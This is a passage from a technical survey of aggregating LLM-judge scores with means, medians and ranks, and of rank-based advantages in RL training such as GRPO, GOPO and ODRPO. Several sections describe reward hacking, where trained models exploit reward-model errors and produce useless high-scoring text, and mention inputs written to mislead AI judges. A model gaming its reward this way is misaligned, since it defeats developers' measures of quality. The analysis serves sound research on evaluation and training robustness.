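with probability at least 1 − e^(−Nβ²/2). C₁ and c are constants that they do not specify. The limit does not shrink as the panel grows. They also prove that no method can push the worst-case error below a constant multiple of σ(√(d/N) + α/(1 − α)), so adding judges cannot remove the effect of contamination.

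For small panels, this bound is less useful than the simple geometric limit because the probability it guarantees is low. Since β is below 1/2, that probability is at most 1 − e^(−3/8), or 31%, for three judges. The version for correlated judges replaces it with 1 − 1/(β²N′), where N′ is the equivalent number of independent judges. This is positive only if N′ is greater than 4, which no panel can reach at the correlations that Acharya and colleagues measured.

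### Results for each type of false score

Acharya and colleagues tested the three rules with publicly downloadable judge models of 4 to 675 billion parameters. HelpSteer 2 provides human ratings from 0 to 4 on five attributes, and HelpSteer 3 provides human preferences between pairs of answers. UltraFeedback's reference ratings come from GPT-4, so errors on that dataset measure disagreement with another model.

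They formed four panels of three judges and replaced each judge's scores for each answer with false ones at rates from 0% to 50%. The table gives the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error.

| False scores | Result |
|---|---|
| Far off the scale, with Cauchy noise | At a 40% rate on HelpSteer 2, the error was 4,951 for the mean and 9.2 for the geometric median. The coordinate-wise median was about as good as the geometric one. |
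| Minimum or maximum at random on each attribute | At a 30% rate on HelpSteer 2, the error was about 1.45 for the mean and 1.18 for the geometric median. The coordinate-wise median did worse than the geometric one. |
| Zero on every attribute | The mean stayed within 0.3 of the geometric median. |
| Mirror image of the truth, so that 3 becomes 1 | The mean stayed within 0.3 of the geometric median. |
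| Truth plus moderate random noise | The mean was slightly better than both medians. |
| None | The geometric median's error was up to 6.4% larger than the mean's, and typically 0.9% larger. |

The ratio of more than 500 in the first row is weak evidence about panels with a working parser. Even 9.2 is more than 8.9, the largest possible distance between two sets of five scores from 0 to 4. A range check would remove these false scores before any of the three rules was applied.

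A range check limits how much false scores can bias the mean. If a share α of the scores is false but within the allowed range of 0 to 4, the mean shifts by at most 4α on average, which is 0.4 points when 10% of the scores are false.

The geometric median still had a large error in the first row because any median can be wrong when two of three judges are bad. If each judge independently fails on 10% of answers, at least two of three fail on 2.8% of answers. This rises to 22% at a failure rate of 30%, and to 35% at a failure rate of 40%. Five judges are safer, since at least three fail on 0.9% of answers at the 10% rate and 16% at the 30% rate. These figures are too low if the same prompts cause several judges to fail.

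The mean does well against zeros and mirror images because many of these false scores are close to the truth; the mirror image of 2, for example, is 2. Suppose the two honest judges have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation s, and the false score is δ below the truth. The mean's average squared error is then δ²/9 + 2s²/9. If the false score is the lowest of the three, the median of the three scores is the lower honest score, and its average squared error is s². The median therefore has the smaller error only if δ is more than about 2.6s, or if the false score is almost exactly right. If s is one point, the median handles a false zero better than the mean only when the answer deserves more than about 2.6 out of 4, or almost exactly zero.

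In the test with moderate noise, all three rules became more accurate as false scores replaced more of the real ones. This suggests that the false scores, which were noisy copies of the truth, were more accurate than the judges' own scores. Robust rules help against large errors in one direction, while the mean works better against imprecision.

Acharya and colleagues also point out that in the second row's test, a panel of three small judges with 38 billion parameters in total had an error of 1.18, compared with 1.55 for the 675-billion-parameter Mistral-Large-3. The comparison favours the panel, because a single judge's false scores can't be offset by scores from other judges. Combining the panel's scores with the mean gave an error of about 1.45, so most of its advantage over the large judge came from the geometric median.

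All the false scores in these tests were artificial. Acharya and colleagues say the most important next step is a large test on naturally occurring failures.

### What this implies for ranks

Acharya and colleagues did not test rank sums or median ranks, so the implications for ranks have to be derived.

A median rank should behave much like the coordinate-wise median. It resists one bad judge out of three but not two. Ranking each attribute separately would also miss the confused judge in the example above, because the scores of 0 and 4 would become a low rank and a high rank. Averaging the attributes before ranking would hide the confusion too, because the two scores average to an ordinary 2.

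A rank sum is an average of bounded values, so it should behave like the mean after a range check. It should therefore avoid the enormous errors in the first row of the table, as a range check would. The tests are no reason to expect rank sums to beat the mean when the false scores lie within the scale.

Ranks do help when judges differ in strictness. On UltraFeedback, three Claude models ordered answers well but scored truthfulness 0.5 to 0.8 points below the reference, while several smaller models scored it about as far above. Ranking within rows removes these offsets, which matters most when some scores are missing.

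A judge that gives every answer the maximum score is also harmless to a rank sum, because its scores all tie and every answer gets the same rank. It does not change the order of the means either, since it adds the same amount to each. But it can change the order of the medians. In a panel of three, the median becomes the higher of the other two judges' scores. Suppose two honest judges give answer P scores of 1 and 3, and answer Q scores of 2 and 2.5, while a third gives both answers the maximum of 4. Q has the higher mean, 2.83 against 2.67, but P has the higher median, 3 against 2.5.

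### How many independent judges a panel is worth

Averaging helps because different judges' errors partly cancel. If N judges have errors with the same variance s², and the correlation between any two judges' errors is g, their mean has a variance of

s²(1 + (N − 1)g)/N.

A panel of N/(1 + (N − 1)g) independent judges would have the same variance, so this number is called the effective panel size.

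| Correlation g | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges | 13 judges | Upper limit, 1/g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 13 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 2.78 | 3.46 | 3.82 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.67 | 1.80 | 1.86 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.36 | 1.38 | 1.43 |

Acharya and colleagues measured the correlation by recording whether each judge's scores for each answer fell within a set distance of the reference. These yes-or-no results had an average correlation of 0.45 to 0.53 between judges, which makes three judges worth about 1.5 independent ones. They also report correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 between the judges' raw scores. But raw scores agree partly because some answers are better, so these figures exaggerate the overlap between errors.

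The same formula applies to rank sums if g is the correlation between the errors in the judges' ranks. Ranking lowers g if a few extreme scores caused the correlation, but makes little difference if the judges make the same ordinary mistakes.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much this reduces accuracy. For each of 1,000 items, nine models from seven companies decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each item was the majority choice of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges.

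The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time. A simulation that kept each judge's error rates and allowed for item difficulty, but made the errors independent, predicted about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected under independence. When all nine gave the same label, it was correct 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% under independence, so unanimity is much weaker evidence than it would be if the judges' errors were independent.

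The best single judge was right 71.8% of the time, almost as often as the panel. On two other sets of 1,000 items, the best judge beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. An evaluator without correct labels would not know which judge was best, so a panel protects against picking a poor one. The better voting rules that Kohli tried, including weighting judges by their true accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

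Medians have the same problem. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median of three language-model judges never beat the most accurate individual judge and trailed it by up to 12.8 percentage points. The comparison favours the individual judge, because it was selected for its accuracy on the same data. On medical questions that a cheaper specialised model got wrong, the three judges gave the same wrong answer as that model in 55.8% of their verdicts, about twice the 27.5% expected if the errors were independent.

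Much larger panels are hardly better. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, collected answers from 32 models on the three kinds of task Kohli used. By the same measure of errors, the 32 judges were worth only 1.97 to 2.23 independent votes.

The number depends on what the panel has to estimate. An evaluator may want the panel's votes to match the share of people who choose each label, such as 60%, 30% and 10%. The 32 judges were about as accurate at this as 2.3 to 3.75 randomly chosen people, depending on the task. Li and colleagues estimate that no matter how many judges of the same kind were added, the panel would be no more accurate than 2.4 to 4.0 people.

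Choosing judges that make different errors can help more than adding judges. In panels of five or seven, Li and colleagues replaced at most two of the most accurate judges with less accurate ones whose errors overlapped less with the rest. This raised their measure of the panel's diversity by 25% to 56% and its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. Finding such replacements requires human labels, because an evaluator has to know which errors the judges share.

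### Biases that most judges share

Effective panel size accounts only for random error. If all judges have the same bias b, the average squared error of their mean score is b² plus the variance of that mean, and adding judges does not reduce b².

Some biases that judges share don't harm a ranking. The medical panel in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* was consistently stricter than human experts, but if it was equally strict with every model, the order of the models was still correct. The paper had 300 expert scores for comparison, so it could adjust the level of the panel's scores.

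A preference for longer answers is worse, because it favours some answers over others. Suppose answer W deserves 75 and a longer answer X deserves 70. Five judges score both without random error, but four of them add 10 points to X for its length.

| | W | X | X's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 75 | 70 | −5 |
| Mean score | 75 | 78 | 3 |
| Median score | 75 | 80 | 5 |
| Rank sum | 6 | 9 | 3 ranks |

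Every rule ranks X first. The median is further from the truth than the mean because it ignores the one unbiased judge. A rule that limits the influence of a minority of bad judges also prevents an accurate minority from correcting the majority's mistake.

No statistical method can separate quality from a superficial feature, such as length, using the judges' scores alone without a further assumption. Shin and Sala (2026) prove this in *VoirDire* for a simple model in which each judge's score is a weighted sum of the two, both hidden. If quality and length are independent and normally distributed, and the judges' weights on quality are uncorrelated with their weights on length and equally large overall, swapping the labels "quality" and "length" leaves the distribution of the scores unchanged, so even unlimited scores could not be used to tell which is which.

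### CARE: modelling shared bias

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) make such an assumption in *CARE*. They model the scores as depending on a hidden quality, some hidden biases that affect many judges, and direct links between a few pairs of judges. CARE starts with the inverse of the judges' covariance matrix, which shows how two judges' scores are related once the other judges' scores are known. It splits this inverse into a sparse part, for the direct links, and a low-rank part, for the hidden quality and biases.

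One version, CARE-SVD, treats the strongest pattern in the low-rank part as quality and weights the judges by how strongly they follow it. If length affects the scores more than quality does, it will measure length instead of quality. The CARE paper suggests using a small set of human-rated answers to choose the right pattern when this is a danger.

Another version, CARE-Tensor, assumes that an answer is either good or bad and that a bias is either present or absent. It looks for three groups of judges whose scores are independent between groups once both facts are known. It then estimates the typical scores for each of the four combinations of quality and bias from the average products of scores from all three groups, and uses these typical scores to calculate the probability that a given answer is good.

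Zhao and colleagues tested both versions on 12 datasets with 11 to 20 small judges of up to 14 billion parameters. Their largest improvement was on UltraFeedback, where CARE-SVD's average error of 0.623 was 26.8% below majority voting's 0.851 but only 9% below the mean's 0.686. CARE-SVD had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical scores. On the six with yes-or-no labels or preferences, CARE-Tensor always beat plain averaging, but CARE-SVD was less accurate than averaging on three.

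On a dataset of peer reviews, one of the biases CARE found correlated with review length (0.49). This is consistent with a preference for longer reviews but does not prove one, because longer reviews may also differ in other ways.

Zhao and colleagues also gave the judges responses that contained no solution at all, such as a single word. Majority voting accepted 44% to 67% of these as correct, depending on the response. CARE-Tensor reduced the rate to between 0% and 50%. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* that inputs written to mislead AI judges often succeed.

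### VoirDire: measuring shared bias

VoirDire replaces the assumption about the strongest pattern with an experiment. It changes a superficial feature of an answer, such as formatting or length, and tries to leave the content intact. The same judges score both versions. If the content is the same, any consistent difference in a judge's scores is bias.

For example, suppose padding an answer raises J1's score by 10 points and J2's by 5, while each point of quality raises both scores by one point. Subtracting J1's score from twice J2's cancels the effect of padding, because 2 × 5 − 10 = 0, and the result still rises by one point for each point of quality. However, if the two judges' random errors are independent and equally large, the result has ten times the variance of the mean of the two scores.

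VoirDire tries to balance bias against noise. It records the score differences for all pairs of answers and finds the combinations of judges most sensitive to the superficial changes. It then shrinks the scores along those combinations and weights the judges to favour variation between different answers and penalise variation between two versions of the same answer.

Reweighting cannot help if all judges react in exactly the same way. If each adds 10 points for padding, every weighted sum that responds to quality also responds to padding. The evaluator then has to measure the effect of padding and subtract it from the padded answers' scores.

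Shin and Sala tested VoirDire on 12 datasets, again with 11 to 20 small judges, using 32 pairs of answers for each type of change. The table shows some of their results.

| Test | Measure | Mean of judges | CARE-SVD | VoirDire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | Average error | 1.089 | 0.694 | 0.508 |
| HelpSteer 2 | Average error | 0.981 | 0.998 | 0.951 |
| Chatbot Arena | Accuracy | 55.1% | 57.2% | 64.6% |
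| CivilComments, on toxic language | Accuracy | 71.5% | 74.7% | 73.9% |
| Added decoration | Change in score | 0.506 | 0.418 | 0.304 |
| Added references | Change in score | 0.325 | 0.286 | 0.234 |

On Yelp, VoirDire's error was 26.8% lower than CARE-SVD's, coincidentally the same percentage as CARE's best result against majority voting. VoirDire's average gains over the best other method on each dataset were smaller, with 7.4% lower error for numerical scores and 2.2 percentage points higher accuracy for labels and preferences. The advantage on added references is also uncertain, because Zhao and colleagues' own experiments gave 0.233 for CARE-SVD on the same test.

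For numerical scores, only eight pairs per type of change gave most of the benefit. Corrections calibrated on other kinds of decoration, such as icons, gave 72% to 81% of the benefit of calibrating on the decoration in the test. Judges that reacted more to superficial changes also tended to agree less with the correct scores, so the pairs can help an evaluator choose judges as well as weight them.

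VoirDire treats a justified difference in scores as bias when a rewrite accidentally changes the content. It also finds only biases related to the changes that somebody thought to test. Generating the pairs requires no correct labels, but Shin and Sala used labelled validation data to choose the types of change and the strength of the correction.

Neither set of experiments included rank sums or medians, so neither shows how much of the improvement ranking alone could achieve. The example with W and X suggests that it would achieve little when most judges share the same bias. Ranking can still be useful after the evaluator corrects the scores for bias. Suppose a judge gives a padded answer 78 and a concise one 75, and paired rewrites show that the padding adds 10 points. Subtracting 10 from the padded answer's score puts the concise answer first, and the evaluator can then rank the corrected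 scores. An evaluator who had kept only the ranks could not tell whether a 10-point correction would reverse them.

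## Ranking reward-model scores during training

During training, a single reward model usually scores every answer, so developers can't check its scores against those of other judges, as an evaluator can with a panel. They still have to choose how strongly each score should change the language model, and some now base that choice on ranks.

### How GRPO uses scores

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers introduced in 2024 for mathematical problems, handles each prompt in four steps:

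1. The language model writes G answers.
2. The reward model scores each answer.
3. Each answer gets an advantage, which is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. An update makes answers with positive advantages more probable and answers with negative advantages less probable, in proportion to the advantage.

Clipping removes the incentive to change any word's probability by more than a set ratio in one update. Training also penalises KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training.

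Answers to mathematical problems are marked right or wrong, so their scores have no outliers. A reward model can give any number as a score, so step 3 depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

### Why order is more reliable than size

Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers, using the Bradley–Terry model. If the rewards of answers P and Q are r(P) and r(Q), the probability that people prefer P is

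1/(1 + e^(−(r(P) − r(Q)))).

If one response's reward score leads another's by 1, the model gives it a 73% probability of being chosen, and a lead of 5 gives 99.3%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed choice. Raising the chosen response's lead from −1 to 1 reduces this loss from 1.31 to 0.31, but raising it from 5 to 10 reduces the loss only from 0.007 to 0.00005, so the data have little effect on the size of a large lead.

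Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) also point out in *ResponseRank* that large datasets typically contain each comparison only once, and one choice cannot show whether 60% or 99% of people would agree with it. The size of the difference between two responses' scores therefore depends on how the reward model generalises from other pairs. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that this training would recover the true differences with unlimited data and a correct Bradley–Terry model.

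The order of the scores is also far from certain. The reward model trained in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) agreed with the labels on about 70% of test pairs.

### GOPO: equally spaced advantages

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, change only step 3 of GRPO. The best answer in the group gets an advantage of 2, the worst gets −2, and the others are equally spaced between them. For the answer in position p from the top, the advantage is

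2 − 4(p − 1)/(G − 1).

This equals four times the share of the other answers that it outscores, minus two. The rule therefore applies the Wilcoxon choice of evenly spaced points within each prompt.

Suppose the reward model gives eight answers the scores 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 and 50.

| Reward | GRPO advantage | GOPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.40 | −2.00 |
| 1.1 | −0.39 | −1.43 |
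| 1.2 | −0.38 | −0.86 |
| 1.3 | −0.38 | −0.29 |
| 1.4 | −0.37 | 0.29 |
| 1.5 | −0.37 | 0.86 |
| 1.6 | −0.36 | 1.43 |
| 50 | 2.65 | 2.00 |

GRPO also limits the outlier. With eight answers, no standardised score can exceed √7, or 2.65, so a reward of 50,000 would get almost the same advantage as a reward of 50. The main harm is to the other seven answers, which GRPO makes less probable by nearly the same amount, so the model learns almost nothing about which of them is better. GOPO still gives those answers clearly different advantages.

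The outlier still comes first under both rules. If the answer that scored 50 is really the worst of the eight, GOPO makes it more probable, whereas a correct ranking would give it −2 and raise each of the others by 0.57.

Ranking limits the outlier more in larger groups. In a group of G answers, the highest possible standardised score is √(G − 1), which is 7.9 for 64 answers, while GOPO's maximum is always 2.

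### GOPO's results

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using 128 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt. The smallest model trained for 500 steps. The larger ones trained for about half as many, stopping when their KL divergence under GOPO reached the smallest model's level.

OpenAI's GPT-5 then compared answers from the GOPO and GRPO models at the same training step. It chose a winner on each of five criteria (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and length), and the answer that won a majority of them won the comparison. GOPO's win rates at individual checkpoints ranged from 46% to 62%. The table averages these rates over all checkpoints and three settings for the randomness of the answers.

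| Model size | Summarising posts | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 55% | 51% |
| 4 billion | 53% | 53% |
| 8 billion | 57% | 53% |

The advantage is small but appears in every row. On IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding commas, the 1.7-billion-parameter GOPO model also reached higher scores at earlier checkpoints.

GOPO reached GRPO's best reward on held-out prompts in about half the training steps. At that point, GPT-5 preferred the GOPO model's answers to the final GRPO model's 50% to 53% of the time, so the two were about equally good. This comparison matters because the rewards came from the reward model used in training, and a model that had learned to exploit that reward model would also show a faster rise in reward.

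### Larger updates as an alternative explanation

GOPO also makes larger updates than GRPO. The average squared advantage is always 1 in GRPO. In GOPO it is 4(G + 1)/(3(G − 1)) for G answers, or 1.71 for eight, so a typical advantage is √1.71, or about 1.31, times as large. Choi and colleagues show that the random part of the update grows by the same factor, and find that GOPO's KL divergence rises faster.

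GOPO's larger advantages could explain some of its faster learning. If the eight rewards are evenly spaced, from 1.0 to 1.7 for example, GRPO's advantages run from −1.53 to 1.53 in equal steps. GOPO's are all 1.31 times as large, so in this case ranking only makes the updates bigger. A separate run with GRPO's advantages multiplied by 1.31 would show how much of the gain comes from their size. A comparison at equal KL divergence would also help, since the existing one matches training steps.

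GOPO makes full-size updates even when all the answers have nearly equal rewards. Rewards from 1.000 to 1.007 produce the same advantages as rewards from 1.0 to 1.7, although the smaller differences may be noise. GRPO has the same problem because it divides by the standard deviation. If all the rewards are exactly equal, GRPO makes no reward-based update. GOPO must give tied answers their average rank to do the same, since breaking ties arbitrarily would give equally rewarded answers advantages from 2 to −2.

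The two rules differ more when most of the rewards are close together and one is far from the rest. Suppose seven rewards run from 1.60 to 1.66 and the eighth is 0.2. GRPO gives the seven close answers advantages between 0.31 and 0.44, and the bad answer −2.64. GOPO gives the answer that scored 1.60 an advantage of −1.43, close to the −2 for the bad answer, even though its reward is only 0.06 below the best. If the reward gaps are accurate, GRPO makes the better update.

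### ODRPO: standardising each threshold

When an AI judge scores answers from 1 to 10, ties are common and the order is noisy. In *ODRPO*, Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026) had a 30-billion-parameter judge score eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts in 16 rounds. They measured agreement between rounds with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every round gives the same order and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median W was 0.614. Some of this disagreement may be harmless, because eight answers from the same model are often about equally good.

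The method splits the score into yes-or-no questions about whether it is at least 2, at least 3, and so on up to 10. It standardises the answers to each question within the group and adds them up. If the judge's score varies between 7 and 8, only the answer to "at least 8" changes.

The result still depends on the sizes of the gaps. Suppose four answers score 7, three score 8, and one gets a mistaken 1. The table shows the size of the gap between 1 and 7 relative to the gap between 7 and 8 under each method.

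| Method | Relative size of the gap |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 6.0 |
| ODRPO, equal weights | 8.8 |
| ODRPO, more weight on thresholds that divide the group evenly | 3.3 |
| The same, with less weight below the median | 1.9 |
| Ranks, with ties averaged | 0.7 |

ODRPO's protection against an isolated low score comes from its weights. With equal weights, ODRPO increases the influence of the mistaken score, because standardising enlarges the result of a question that only one answer fails, and the wrongly scored answer fails six such questions.

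Patel and colleagues trained two models, of 4 and 7 billion parameters, and tested them on factual accuracy, chat and instruction following. With the last weighting in the table, ODRPO raised the average score by 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points over GRPO and a similar method that divides by the mean. In one comparison, instruction following got worse. For the larger model with GRPO, equal weights averaged 47.8%, close to the best weighting's 48.1%, so isolated false scores may not have been the main problem in these runs.

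Having the judge score each answer repeatedly was less effective than using ODRPO. With the method that divides by the mean, taking the most common of 16 scores raised the chat win rate from 53.2% to 54.6%. ODRPO reached 57.2% with one score per answer.

### ResponseRank: ranking the strength of preferences

Ranking can also help earlier, when developers train the reward model. Kaufmann and colleagues use it to recover some information about how strong a preference is, which single comparisons lack. People tend to choose faster when their preference is strong, and annotators are more likely to agree on a clear case. But response time and agreement are noisy signals, and some people choose slowly even when their preference is strong.

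ResponseRank ranks comparisons by strength only within groups where the signal of strength has a consistent meaning, such as one person's response times. The reward model then learns to assign larger reward differences to higher-ranked comparisons. A group with a single comparison gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, so developers can include comparisons that have no such signal.

On MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations per comparison, ranking by annotator agreement improved accuracy on the separate RewardBench 2 test by 3.0 percentage points. Ranking by agreement also matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer comparisons. Annotators' stated preference strength added only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Response times did not help, possibly because annotators also spent time explaining their choices.

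The gain from agreement suggests that score sizes contain useful information when there is a reliable sign of strength. A developer whose reward model uses such a sign has less reason to discard the sizes afterwards by ranking the scores.

### When the right order is enough

Nishimori and colleagues prove that a reward with the right order is enough to improve a model. Let q(a) be the reference model's probability of answer a, and r(a) its reward. The model that best balances average reward against a KL penalty of strength β gives each answer a probability proportional to

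q(a) e^(r(a)/β).

If r correctly orders every pair of answers with different true rewards, this model has a higher average true reward than the reference model. It multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that increases with r, so answers with higher true rewards have larger factors. The change in average true reward equals the covariance between the true reward and this factor, which is therefore positive.

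The theorem has four conditions:

- The set of possible answers is finite, and at least two have different true rewards.
- The reference model gives every answer a positive probability.
- The reward orders every pair with different true rewards correctly.
- Training finds the exact optimum.

The order of the learned rewards does not determine how large the improvement is. Suppose three answers with true rewards of 10, 9 and 0 are equally likely, so the average true reward is 6.33, and β is 1. Learned rewards of 3, 2 and 1 raise the average to 8.85, while learned rewards of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, which have the same order, raise it only to 6.37.

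The third condition is the hardest to meet. A reward model that ranks 70% of pairs correctly does not meet it, and a few wrongly ranked pairs can make the model being trained worse, as in the earlier example where a flawed reward ranked the worst of three outputs first.

Nishimori and colleagues also show how to learn the right order from labels with random errors. Let z be the reward of the answer marked as better minus that of the other answer, and let ℓ(z) be the loss. They choose a loss for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) always equals a constant K. If errors flip a share ε of the labels, the expected loss becomes

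(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK.

If ε is below one half, the same reward minimises the loss with and without errors. The usual logistic loss lacks this property, and it grows without limit as the response labelled worse scores further above the one labelled better.

They tested the idea on a 3-billion-parameter model that learned directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. When 40% of the labels in the UltraFeedback data were flipped, the model won 60.7% of comparisons with reference answers, while the same model trained with the logistic loss won 55.5%. With no flipped labels, the figures were 63.3% and 60.3%.

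The guarantee requires unlimited data and labelling errors that are equally likely for every pair. Real annotators break the second condition because they make more mistakes on close pairs, and a labeller who misreports preferences on chosen topics breaks it too.

### Errors that ranking removes and errors that it keeps

Very large rewards can make a KL penalty ineffective. Kwa and colleagues write the reward as true quality plus error. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed and quality is not, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model and no gain in true quality.

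Suppose the reference model gets a reward above t with probability 1/t². Another model behaves the same, except that it gets a reward above 10,000 once in a thousand answers instead of once in a hundred million. Its average reward is higher by about 10 or more, but its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.01. If it instead gets a reward above 1,000,000 once in 100,000 answers, the gain is just as large and the divergence is about 0.00015.

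Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this. If all advantages lie between −2 and 2, changing one answer in a thousand moves the average advantage by at most 0.004.

But training also searches for answers that the reward model scores highly, including those it overrates. Kwa and colleagues model this search as keeping only answers whose reward exceeds a threshold. If the reward's error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the kept answers eventually falls back to the average of all answers as the threshold rises. The selection depends only on the order of the rewards, so ranking them first would not change which answers are kept.

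For example, suppose the true quality of answers is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward equals quality except that a random 1% of answers get 100 extra points.

| Share of answers selected | Average quality if all rewards are correct | Average quality with the error |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 1.62 |
| Top 5% | 2.06 | 1.72 |
| Top 2% | 2.42 | 1.33 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 0.00 |

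Stricter selection helps at first, but eventually it picks mostly overrated answers. The table would be the same if the error were a million points or if selection used ranks.

About 7.7% of groups of eight would contain at least one overrated answer, and GOPO would give one overrated answer in each of those groups the maximum advantage of 2. If the overrated answers share a feature the model can learn, such as the apologies mentioned earlier, each update makes them appear in more groups.

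Selecting for higher rewards can stop improving quality even when the error is not heavy-tailed. In another example by Kwa and colleagues, quality is again standard normal. The reward has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 when quality is between −1 and 1, and no error otherwise. Almost all answers with very high rewards are then mediocre ones with large errors, so selecting ever higher rewards cannot raise average quality above 1. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of link between error and quality explains why researchers see quality fall during training even though the reward models they tested appear to have light tails.

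Limiting rewards can also hide differences that matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to avoid huge losses if its rewards were clipped. In GOPO, the worst of eight answers gets −2 whether it is dangerous or only slightly clumsy.

### Tests of bounded rewards against reward hacking

The closest tests of whether ranks could prevent reward hacking use bounded rewards that keep answers in the same order. Fu and colleagues propose Preference as Reward (PAR), which compares each answer with the reference model's answers to the same prompt. The reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the answer being scored. It lies between 0 and 1 and levels off once that answer is clearly better than the reference answers.

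They first tested PAR with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method than GRPO. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards, and very large rewards can make these predictions unstable. The table shows how often a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model beat the same model before PPO training on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat test, after correction for answer length. An AI model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the answers.

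| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original reward | 0.1% |
| Standardised by its running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | 0.0% |
| Rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

With the original reward, the reward kept rising while the answers became useless. Some were long strings of impressive words that made little sense.

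Standardising and clipping did not help. One likely reason is that both use a running mean, which rises with the model's scores, so the model can always gain from a higher score. PAR's reference answers stay fixed, so the model gains little once it beats them nearly every time. GOPO compares each answer with others from the current model, and one of the eight is always best. In this respect it is closer to the methods that failed, although it has no critic to destabilise.

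PAR helped much less in GRPO. When Fu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with the original reward, its win rate fell from about 68% to 52% while the reward kept rising. With PAR, the reward and the win rate also diverged, but the final win rate was about 62%. Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from comparisons without a reward model during training, reached about 74%.

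Fu and colleagues attribute much of PAR's benefit to a more stable critic, and GRPO has no critic. GRPO's standardisation may also undo the way PAR levels off high rewards. Suppose three answers beat a reference answer by 4, 5 and 6 points. PAR turns these leads into 0.982, 0.993 and 0.998, which are almost equal. GRPO then subtracts their mean and divides by their small standard deviation, giving −1.36, 0.36 and 1.00, so the update is as large as it would be without PAR.

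The reward model's ranking of answers also becomes less reliable near the top. Fu and colleagues found that PAR's probabilities matched the judge's verdicts fairly well up to about 0.8, but above that, higher values were a weaker indication of actual quality. GOPO gives its largest positive advantages to the answers with the highest rewards, so it relies most on the least reliable part of the ranking.

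GOPO's results are weak evidence about reward hacking. Choi and colleagues used only Qwen3 models, and in Fu and colleagues' GRPO runs, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model showed no sustained reward hacking even with the original reward. Its final win rate was about 84% with that reward, compared with 81% with PAR. Choi and colleagues also compared GOPO with GRPO at each step, not with the starting model, so their win rates would not show a decline in both.

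Correcting the order requires information about what the reward model gets wrong. *IR³* (2026) splits the reward into an estimated clean part and a part that comes from exploiting flaws, then either trains on the clean part alone or subtracts the other part as a penalty. Suppose answer P has a clean reward of 5 and gains 4 from a flaw, while answer Q has a clean reward of 7 and gains nothing. The original rewards rank P first, by 9 to 7. Using only the clean part puts Q first, which no rank transform of the original rewards could do. The method depends on separating the two parts correctly, since a mistake could penalise good answers.

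*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) also addresses the source of the error, which it identifies as reward models generalising from the wrong features. It changes how the reward model learns and adds a penalty to limit how far the distribution of the language model's answers drifts within the reward model's internal representation.

Developers can also stop training before answer quality falls. In Fu and colleagues' PPO runs with PAR, the training reward levelled off while the win rate was still high, which gave a practical signal to stop. GOPO's advantages cannot give this signal because they add up to zero in every group, however good or bad the answers are. Developers using GOPO therefore have to track the original rewards and compare them with an independent measure of quality.

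## How many coordinated raters can overturn a rank-based result

A dishonest rater can change the winner without submitting any unusual scores. In the five-judge matrix without the parsing error, W leads X by 19 to 16, and J5's honest ranking is W, X, Y, Z. Suppose the company that runs J5 wants X to win and makes J5 report X, Y, Z, W instead.

| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
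| J2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| J3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| J4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| J5, false | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Rank sum | 16 | 17 | 11 | 6 |
| Median rank | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

X now wins by 17 to 16. The median rank still puts W first. So does pairwise majority, because J1, J2 and J3 all rank W above X. If J3 reports the same false order, X wins under all three rules. Two false orders out of five are enough because J4's honest order also ranks X above W.

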